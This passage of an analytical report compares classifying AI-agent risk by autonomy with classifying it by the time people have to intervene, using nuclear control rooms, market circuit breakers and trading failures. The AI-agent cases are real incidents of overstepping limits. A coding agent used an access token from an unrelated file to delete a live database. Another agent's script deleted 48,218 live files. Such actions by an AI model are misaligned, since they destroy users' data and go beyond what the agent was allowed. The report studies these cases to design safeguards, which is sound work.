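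The US figures also leave out one of the four crews that attempted the complicated version, in which the tube broke just as they were refilling the generator, so that the water they were adding could mask the leak. The crews took 11.2, 24.5, 33.0 and 94.5 minutes. Xing and colleagues exclude the slowest because they attribute its delay to errors in thinking, which the formula counts separately. This is reasonable, but with a median of 21 minutes and a spread of 0.28, fewer than one crew in ten million would take as long as 94.5 minutes, yet one of these four did. Anyone who uses the time data without the separate allowance for wrong diagnoses will badly underestimate the danger.

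Operators can also respond more slowly when a problem develops slowly. In two further real ruptures, the leaks were less than half as large as in any of the other six. The crews took about 29 minutes to diagnose the rupture, compared with 4.8 minutes for the large leaks, and they took 49 minutes to isolate the generator. Xing and colleagues suggest that the operators may have felt no urgency, while earlier researchers blamed ambiguous signs. Either way, the slower response uses up part of the extra time that a slow leak allows. The same could happen with an AI agent that corrupts a few records a day. The company might have weeks to act, but each day's evidence would be easy to dismiss.

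### What extra time improves

Time matters more for some parts of an intervention than for others. In the studies that Xing and colleagues collected, time pressure, stress and fatigue multiplied the error rate by 1.5 to 7 when people had to understand a situation or decide what to do, but by only 1.2 to 2 when they had to detect a signal. Practised physical actions were often unaffected, and in some studies people made slightly fewer errors when hurried. A longer window therefore helps most when the problem is unfamiliar. If staff only have to press an off switch, and have rehearsed doing so, a few minutes beyond the time they need to reach it will help little.

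Trained people with adequate time still fail to notice a signal, or carry out an action wrongly, between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 attempts. The lowest error rates for diagnosis are between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. For decisions they are around 1 in 100, though few studies have measured decisions. Many of these rates come from simulator sessions in which colleagues checked one another's work. The rates are lower than the 5 per cent assumed in the earlier worked examples, but they are close to the best that people can do.

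Interruptions can use up much of a long window. In one experiment, people took about 14 minutes to make a complex decision when interruptions were rare and 28 minutes when they were frequent, and frequent interruptions also made them less accurate. On simple decisions, interruptions made people slightly faster. An engineer who answers messages while supervising an agent could therefore need twice as long to handle complex problems.

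Operators checking several values at once made errors 20 per cent of the time with conventional displays and 11 per cent with displays that showed trends and normal ranges as graphics. The Halden benchmark took place in a fully digital control room, and Xing and colleagues suggest this may be why its crews were two or three minutes faster than most others in the simple version. The crews and plants also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Familiarity with the equipment had a clearer effect in a test with four crews in a digital control room. Those who already knew the simulator needed about 9 seconds for each step of a procedure, while those new to it needed 16. A company that replaces its monitoring screens may therefore temporarily increase the time its operators need, even if the new screens are better.

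### Giving people no credit for the first minutes

Engineers have responded to this evidence by dividing the work between operators and automatic systems according to the time available. Bainbridge recommended something similar. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would automate it. Where the process can safely wait for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

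The best-known sceptic about human supervision judges where it can work by how much time the operator has to intervene. She objects to designers who assume that an operator will be ready the moment the automation fails.

The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that designers must allow before they count on an operator's action in a safety analysis. If the plant needs the action sooner, the action has to be automatic. German rules set a single period of thirty minutes, during which automatic systems must keep the plant safe without operators' help. Operators may act earlier, but the safety case cannot depend on it.

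These rules set the earliest point at which designers may count on people to act, but people may not have finished by then. On the fitted curve for the complicated Halden version, 28 per cent of crews would still be working on the leak after thirty minutes. A designer who needs the generator isolated by then would have to automate the task or extend the deadline.

Alarm standards address another part of the problem, whether operators can take in all the alarms they receive. The industry guide EEMUA 191 treats up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. At Milford Haven, alarms came at about 25 times that rate just before the explosion. The guide aims to remove alarms that require no response, so that the remaining ones are worth reading. IChemE says that a vessel like the one in the flare system should also have a critical alarm for high liquid levels, linked to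 a way of removing the liquid quickly enough to prevent an overflow.

One weakness of automatic protection is that people can switch it off. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started when they should have, but the crew turned them down a few minutes later. Any rule that relies on automation for the first minutes must also specify who may override it and on what evidence. Intervention can therefore make things worse, and a classification that counts only the chance of success omits that risk.

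### Crews in control rooms and people who supervise agents

Most people who supervise AI agents are worse prepared than a reactor crew. The crew is licensed, practises emergencies in a simulator and works in a room built for the purpose. An engineer responsible for an agent may have none of this preparation and other work to do as well. Gaube and colleagues list further differences: AI systems are opaque and give varying results, their performance can change over time, and agents acting on their own over many steps can go wrong in new ways. Companies also deploy new systems quickly, which leaves little time to learn how they fail. Crew response times should therefore be treated as a best case for AI agents, at least where people have to understand a fault before they can fix it.

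Supervising several agents at once would widen the gap. A 2009 experiment at Halden compared crews of three licensed operators running one reactor with crews of three running two reactors with the help of automation. Nine crews each worked through eight scenarios, and the researchers scored their performance from 0 to 100:

| | One reactor | Two reactors, with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scenarios | 82.5 | 75.5 |
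| Difficult scenarios | 66.2 | 45.7 |

The second reactor lowered the crews' performance by 7 points in easy scenarios and about 20 in difficult ones. Someone watching ten agents may likewise keep up on an ordinary day but fall behind when one behaves strangely, particularly if the others keep sending approval requests.

In other respects, people who supervise agents have an easier job. Cutting off an agent's access usually does little harm and leaves nothing like a hot reactor core to manage, although payments or messages already on their way may still arrive. Staff can therefore often stop the agent first and diagnose the problem later, as the refinery should have done with its process. They may also be able to inspect an exact copy of a damaged database, while nobody at Three Mile Island could look inside the reactor. Gaube and colleagues also describe a slower kind of oversight, in which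 developers look for trends over many tasks and then retrain or redesign the system. This can reveal a gradual fault that no single output would show, but it mostly prevents future harm and cannot recover a payment that has already gone out.

The control-room evidence most strongly supports classifying risk by time when little time is available. In the eight real tube ruptures, the fastest crew took 11 minutes to isolate the leak, even though the crews were trained and had a written procedure for that fault. If an agent's action becomes permanent within five minutes and the problem must be diagnosed first, a company should assume that staff will fail, and build the protection into the software or delay the action. When more time is available, extra minutes help much less than they appear to unless staff can check the agent's account against an independent source and have the authority to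 stop it before they know what is wrong.

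## Whether halts can create time: high-frequency trading

Financial markets have long dealt with actions that people are too slow to correct. Trading programs can place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, so people cannot approve or check each one. Exchanges and brokers therefore rely on halts and limits that take effect automatically, and people investigate afterwards. Failures of these safeguards are unusually well documented because exchanges record the time of every order and regulators publish detailed accounts.

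Trading programs are also a hard case for autonomy scales. The program that set off the 2010 flash crash followed one rule: sell at 9 per cent of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. A scale based on how much a system decides for itself, like that of Mitchell and colleagues, would put this program near the bottom, while one based on the user's role would put it higher, because nobody approved its individual orders. Neither scale would measure how quickly the program acted.

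### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used this program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and it trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' timeline:

| New York time | What happened |
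|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The program started selling into an already nervous market |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price fell 5.1 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders were down to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the exchange's software paused trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then began to rise |
| 3:08 | The price was nearly back to where it had started |

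Terrence Duffy, the exchange's executive chairman, explained the pause to Congress five days later (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). The software detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next stop order. If stop orders are about to trade more than 6 index points away, the software halts trading for five seconds. In the half-second before the pause, the price had dropped 12.75 points on sales of only 1,100 contracts. During the pause, traders could still cancel or change their orders and enter new ones at a stated price.

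Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing. The fastest reactor crew in the previous section took 11 minutes to deal with a fault it had trained for. The pause therefore probably gave time to other programs, and to traders who were already looking for a chance to buy. Stopping the collapse did not require a diagnosis, because the problem was a lack of buyers.

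Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery. His best evidence is that E-mini futures and a fund holding the same 500 companies had fallen almost in step until the pause, after which the futures stopped falling while the share market continued down. But he ran the exchange that had installed the pause. He also said that several firms resumed buying at the lowest price, about when the pause began, so the fall might have ended without it.

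Kirilenko and colleagues support short pauses for a different reason. Using records of every trade, they found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could. A pause followed by an auction removes the advantage of being first. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised US regulators agreed that the five-second pause had worked well but thought it might be too short if major news broke. CME now uses pauses of different lengths. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes one of a few seconds, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause in index futures if they move more than 3.5 per cent within an hour late in the trading day, after the stock market has closed.

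Individual shares had no such protection in 2010. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel all of these trades, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. The time to irreversibility for these trades was therefore hours, even though each had taken a fraction of a second.

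### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the mistake in detail.

The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began putting new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened on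 1 August, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, and it could not detect when those orders were complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

Knight had 89 minutes to switch the router off before it made any of the 4 million trades. The market opened at 9:30, and from 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

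The notice delay after the opening was short, because senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up in an internal account. They could not tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources, and their monitoring screen was running late and didn't show the account's limit. Technicians then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

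Knight's mistake resembles the one at the Milford Haven refinery, where staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. Knight's technicians did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the router. Knight had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect one.

An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster than even a well-prepared technician. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router in about a second at that pace. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but one of $200 million would still have acted in under a minute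 and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

In the third case, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. At $7,684.40 a unit, that made an order for $444 billion.

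A data feed was down that morning, so the field the trader used to check the order's value multiplied the quantity by −1 and showed −58,000,000. The trader expected a figure of 58 million and carried on. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which nobody could override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A final box gave the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

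| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to continue until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

This trader was in the loop by any definition. The warnings stayed open until the trader responded, so there was enough time to reconsider, but the order still went through. A classification based only on how long a person had to approve an action would have rated this arrangement as safe.

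Selling began at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, saw a position of the wrong size and direction, and found the mistake. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. Noticing the error took about ten minutes, and stopping the order took another three and a half. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent. The fall wiped out €300 billion of value at one point, according to Bloomberg figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024). Citigroup lost $48 million.

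Other people were supposed to be watching the trader's orders. The team that monitored such orders had gone on leave eight minutes before the error and handed over to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. As prices fell, it was calling other traders to ask what was wrong with the market. A second team, whose monitoring system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

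The slow pace of selling did the most to limit the damage. Citigroup had chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the day to get close to the average market price, and this happened to give people time to intervene. After nearly 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received. Automatic suspensions also helped, but one of them was looser than it should have been. It stopped trading in a share once the price had moved 15 per cent since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 per cent in the turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

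The FCA found that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, so the bank, like Knight, already had the safeguard in another part of the firm.

Knight's router used no judgement, and Citigroup's algorithm followed a schedule after a person had approved it, so an autonomy scale based on discretion would have missed both dangers. These cases show that a system with little discretion can do great damage, but not how often this happens. Regulators investigated them because they went wrong, and similar programs trade every day without harm.

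### How each safeguard works

Markets now use several safeguards, which differ in what sets them off and in how much time they leave people:

| Safeguard | What detects the problem | What stops | What people can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order, or a firm's total exposure, exceeds a set size | The order, before it reaches the market | Correct it and try again, with no deadline |
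| Pause of a few seconds | Orders are about to move a futures price too far | Trading in that contract | Add, change or cancel orders |
| Price band for one share | Quotes reach a limit above or below the recent average price | Trades outside the band, then all trading in the share for five minutes if quotes stay at the limit for 15 seconds | Look for news and place orders for a reopening auction |
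| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below its previous close | All US share trading, for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third | Check positions, find money and talk to clients |
| Cancelling everything | A person or program at the firm decides that something is wrong | All of the firm's unfilled orders | Find the fault and deal with the trades already made |

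The first four safeguards work without human intervention, much as nuclear rules don't allow safety to depend on what operators do in the first minutes of an accident. They also don't require anyone to diagnose the problem first. For example, a price band works the same way whether a share is falling because of a typing error, a faulty program or a real bankruptcy.

Pre-trade limits are the only controls that leave no harm to undo. Since 2010 an SEC rule has required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The credit and capital limits matter because a program can stay under a limit on single orders by sending many smaller ones. CME capped E-mini orders at 2,000 contracts, but the mutual fund's program could still sell 75,000 this way. Knight's losses also came from millions of small orders.

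Price bands catch sudden moves better than gradual ones. Moise and Flaherty explain that the band follows the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute, that average stays only about 2.5 per cent above the current price. With a band of 5 per cent, the share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. This is partly deliberate, since the rule should not stop investors from reacting to bad news, but a slow malfunction would not trigger a pause either.

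The market-wide circuit breaker is the only halt in the table long enough for people to hold a meeting. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), each of the first two levels can stop trading only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m. An earlier version didn't take effect in the Flash Crash because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 per cent, and the rules at that hour required a fall of 20 per cent.

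The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange immediately. Traders call this a kill switch. Someone still has to decide to use it, and it can't reverse trades that have already gone through. Knight would have had to use one early in its 45 minutes to avoid most of the loss.

### More than 1,200 halts in one morning

The biggest test of price bands came on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy sent share prices down at the opening. The bands triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Those 327 products were halted more than three times each on average, while about 80 per cent of all exchange-traded products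 were not halted at all.

One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 10.8 per cent in its second minute of trading, and trading then stopped for five minutes. Within about two minutes of reopening, the fund fell another 9.5 per cent and rose 21.6 per cent before a second halt interrupted the recovery. The first halt may have prevented some panic, but it did not help traders agree on a price.

Traders lacked the information they needed to use the five minutes. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because dealers buy one and sell the other when the prices diverge. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, so dealers were guessing at the value of many funds. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fund holding no shares from that exchange was disrupted just as badly that morning, according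 to Nadig (2015) in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, blame a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of the orders that normally absorb it.

The reopening rules made things worse. Some halts began within a minute of the previous one ending, according to ICI, the American fund industry's association, and exchanges did not coordinate how they restarted trading. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that limits on how far a price could move in a reopening auction slowed the rebound. If a fund's price had fallen too far, a narrow limit could stop it from returning to a sensible level in one step.

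The market-wide circuit breaker should arguably have halted all trading for 15 minutes, but it relied on the published S&P 500, which understated the fall. An SEC staff note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the published index fell only 5.2 per cent because it still used Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened in New York. Measured by live trades, the shares in the index had fallen about 8 per cent, past the 7 per cent trigger. An automatic halt can fail because of a misleading instrument reading, just as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

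Exchanges changed the rules afterwards. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes wider limits for reopening auctions and automatic extensions of a halt when buy and sell orders are too unbalanced. A year after the crash, Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reported that the exchanges were agreeing on common procedures. The extensions are important because they make the length of a halt depend on whether it has given enough buyers time to arrive.

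None of this proves that the market would have done better without halts. Studying an earlier period, Moise and Flaherty found that prices usually returned to within the old band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses occurred during a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. They also found that price bands did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, their proxy for obvious errors, compared with the simpler pauses that preceded them. Both periods had halts, so the comparison provides little evidence about a market without them.

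### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A halt might also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Someone who expects trading to stop when the market is down 7 per cent, and fears being stuck with shares, has a reason to sell at 6 per cent. If enough people do this, they push the market down to 7 per cent. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience fits the argument. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time reaching the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that night.

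In the United States, trading stopped for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent as the coronavirus spread. The index did not reach the 13 per cent limit on any of those days. The American limits were six points apart, compared with two in China. The wider gap may have helped, since a trader who sold after a halt did not have to fear that the next one was moments away.

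Limits can also delay selling without reducing it. Index futures, which could not fall more than 5 per cent overnight, reached that limit before the stock market opened on 9 March, as investingLive's *US equity futures circuit break triggered* (2020) reported. The market-wide halt followed within about five minutes of the opening. Traders had already had hours to think, and many had evidently decided to sell. This is to be expected when a pandemic rather than a malfunction causes the fall, because the reason for selling remains after a 15-minute halt.

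Two findings about single shares count against a strong magnet effect. Moise and Flaherty report that when quotes reached the edge of a price band, they usually came back within 15 seconds without a pause. If traders had been rushing to get out, more of those cases should have ended in a halt. Nadig notes that 60 per cent of the halts on 24 August 2015 came while prices were rising from their lows, when there was no fall to escape. Neither finding is conclusive, because no one can observe the same morning both with and without halts. The evidence does suggest that placing two limits close together is a bad idea.

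More capable trading systems could make halts less effective. In April 2025, Britain's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that AI models built on similar data might take the same positions and sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. A price band would still detect the resulting fall, because it responds only to the price. But a pause helps by giving buyers time to arrive, and it would help less if every model decided during the pause to sell.

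### What companies can copy for AI agents

An automatic limit on an agent's total activity is the easiest safeguard to copy. In the earlier example, an agent deleted 2,000 active customer accounts. A limit on the size of each deletion would not have helped, because each removed only one account. A rule that paused the agent after 200 deletions, until someone had looked at a sample, could have saved most of them. Such a rule doesn't depend on predicting what might go wrong, but someone has to choose a sensible limit and review it, or it may end up like Citigroup's 15 per cent.

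The Citigroup trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings at once, and an employee who approves an agent's requests all day may learn to dismiss them too. Warnings are therefore a poor substitute for a hard block, which the person approving the action cannot override. The company should use a hard block where a mistake would be large and permanent.

Companies can also make an agent carry out its work in stages. When an action consists of many small steps, the harm done before anyone stops it is roughly:

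harm = harm per minute × (notice delay + time to stop)

Suppose an agent has misread the account numbers on 1,000 invoices, and that people need 14 minutes to notice and stop it, as at Citigroup. If it pays 200 invoices a minute, it finishes in five minutes and the money is gone. If it pays 5 a minute, it has paid 70 when they stop it, and the other 930 are safe. Slowing the agent to a fortieth of its speed does no harm if the invoices aren't due until Friday, but the same slowdown would be unacceptable for an agent that blocks attacks on a computer network.

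Staging can't help with a single large payment, because the first step does all the harm. The halt has to come between the instruction and the transfer, as a delay. This only helps if somebody looks at the payment during the delay and can see something that the person who approved it did not.

Halts work in markets partly for reasons that don't apply to agents. The E-mini trades on one exchange, so one piece of software can stop all trading in it at once. Shares trade in many places, and Duffy complained that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them during the Flash Crash, orders moved to other venues with fewer buyers. Agents are far more scattered, since one may use a company's email, its bank and a dozen outside services, each with its own controls. Stopping it in one place may leave it running in the others. A company can get closer to a central halt by routing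 all of an agent's actions through a single gateway that the company controls.

Markets also have a price, and a fall in it can trigger a halt before anyone knows the cause. Few agents produce a comparable number. Counts of deletions, payments or messages can reveal an agent that does too much, but they would not reveal one that gives customers wrong advice at a normal rate, because someone would have to read the advice to find the mistake.

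Exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash because every broker involved had accepted rules for cancelling obviously mistaken trades. A company can similarly agree in advance with its bank or regular suppliers on how long either side has to reverse a mistaken order, but it cannot make such an agreement with a stranger who has just received a confidential file.

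## Where the two classifications disagree: deployed AI agents

The choice between classifying by autonomy and classifying by time matters most where agents do things that nobody can undo. It is hard to find out how often they do, because most agents work inside companies that publish nothing about them. Anthropic has a partial view, since its customers' agents send their requests through its service. For its February 2026 study, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude read each one in context and classify it:

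| Claude's classification | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person appears to be in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The action appears irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

The 73 per cent figure is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a user's message even though nobody is directing the agent. Being in the loop "in some way" is also a looser standard than approving each action.

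About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible, but one agent can make many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of making at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in jobs such as customer service, which would mean that many agents make none and a few make dozens.

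The 0.8 per cent figure also depends on facts that a transcript may not contain, such as whether a deleted database had a backup.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the user must approve each of the agent's actions, but can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Experienced users interrupt about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions.

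These two trends fit together because people who approve every step can refuse one before it happens and so seldom need to interrupt, while those who have turned approvals off can object only by stopping the agent while it works. Experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they are still paying attention. It advises regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. This advice is close to the argument for classifying risk by the time available for intervention.

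However, the interruption rate is weak evidence that people can prevent harm by interrupting an agent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by cases where Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). Most of these interruptions seem to have been meant to guide the work rather than prevent harm. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions went ahead uninterrupted.

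Users also need time to interrupt an agent. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks every ten minutes can redirect a 45-minute turn, but can't stop a command that finishes in seconds.

An agent can also stop itself, which gives people as long as they like to respond. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11 per cent of its stops were requests for approval before an action. This safeguard works only if the model detects its own uncertainty. It is most valuable on complex work, where people are less involved. On Anthropic's wider service, a person was involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for complex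 ones.

Use has grown since. A later Anthropic report, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, found that users averaged 20 hours a week and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Even if the share of irreversible actions stays below 1 per cent, their number is probably rising quickly.

### High autonomy with low risk, and the reverse

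Claude's scores for autonomy and risk diverge in more places than the health checks and laboratory chemicals described in the first section. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores, both out of 10:

| What the agent does | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trades cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sends meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installs bug fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
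| Retrieves patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Plants hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Anthropic picked these clusters because they were extreme, so the clusters can show that autonomy and risk diverge but not how often. Few clusters scored high on both. The last row is probably mostly security tests.

Time to intervene wouldn't reproduce these risk scores either. They seem to depend mostly on severity. Nobody can unsend a reminder, and a cryptocurrency trade is usually final, yet both scored low. A bad bug fix scored higher, although engineers can often restore the previous version within minutes. The medical records best support the time-based view, because a person who has read someone else's diagnosis can't be made to forget it.

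The study is also limited to one provider and to the period from late 2025 to early 2026. It scores each call separately, so it would miss a serious mistake made up of many steps that each look harmless. Long jobs contribute more calls than short ones, which gives extra weight to software engineering, the source of nearly half the sample. Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work before it takes effect. Evidence of actual harm has to come from incidents.

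### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, one of its coding agents deleted the company's live database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account, written before the outcome was known. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data.

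The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the database in nine seconds |
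| Within 10 minutes | Crane has contacted Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday morning | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway can't yet say whether it can recover the data, and PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup |
| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

Under Railway's published rules, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and a deletion sent as a command took effect immediately. Crane noticed the deletion quickly, but under those rules the time to irreversibility was nine seconds, so the time available for intervention was already negative when Crane raised the alarm.

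Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters such as a fire in a data centre. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway restored everything, so the real time to irreversibility was at least about three days. But nobody outside Railway could have counted on that. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asked for help after deleting a volume by command on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

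The classification should use the nine-second figure. Railway was able to recover the data but had not promised to, so the deletion did not count as reversible. A company that rated its agent on the hope that an undisclosed backup existed would have been right in the PocketOS case only by luck.

Recovery also didn't prevent all the harm. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

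Railway used to allow 48 hours to undo a deletion made by clicking a button on its website, but no time to undo the same deletion if a program sent the command, even though programs act faster than people. It has since extended the 48 hours to commands. If the agent repeated its mistake today and Crane again noticed within ten minutes, there would be at least 47 hours and 50 minutes left to undo it. The agent would be as autonomous as before, so its rating on an autonomy scale would not reflect the improvement.

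### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project. The post has since disappeared, as TechRadar noted in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in Russian, in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

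The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock options. The first ten went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The eleventh was to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes without touching the original. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to clear out the old copy.

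The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the disk. These pointed to the live project, and the script followed them and deleted what it found. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were from the old mirror and 48,218 were live files. The script also destroyed much of the local Git history, the record of earlier versions from which the developer might have restored the files. There was no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

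The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The notice delay was therefore at least 103 seconds, and the time to irreversibility for each file was almost zero.

A limit on deletions would have worked well here. The job called for about 7,300 deletions, so the developer could have set the limit at 7,500. At 539 deletions a second, the script would have reached the limit in 14 seconds, with at least 40,700 live files untouched. A current copy on another machine would have been even better, because the developer could have restored the deleted files from it.

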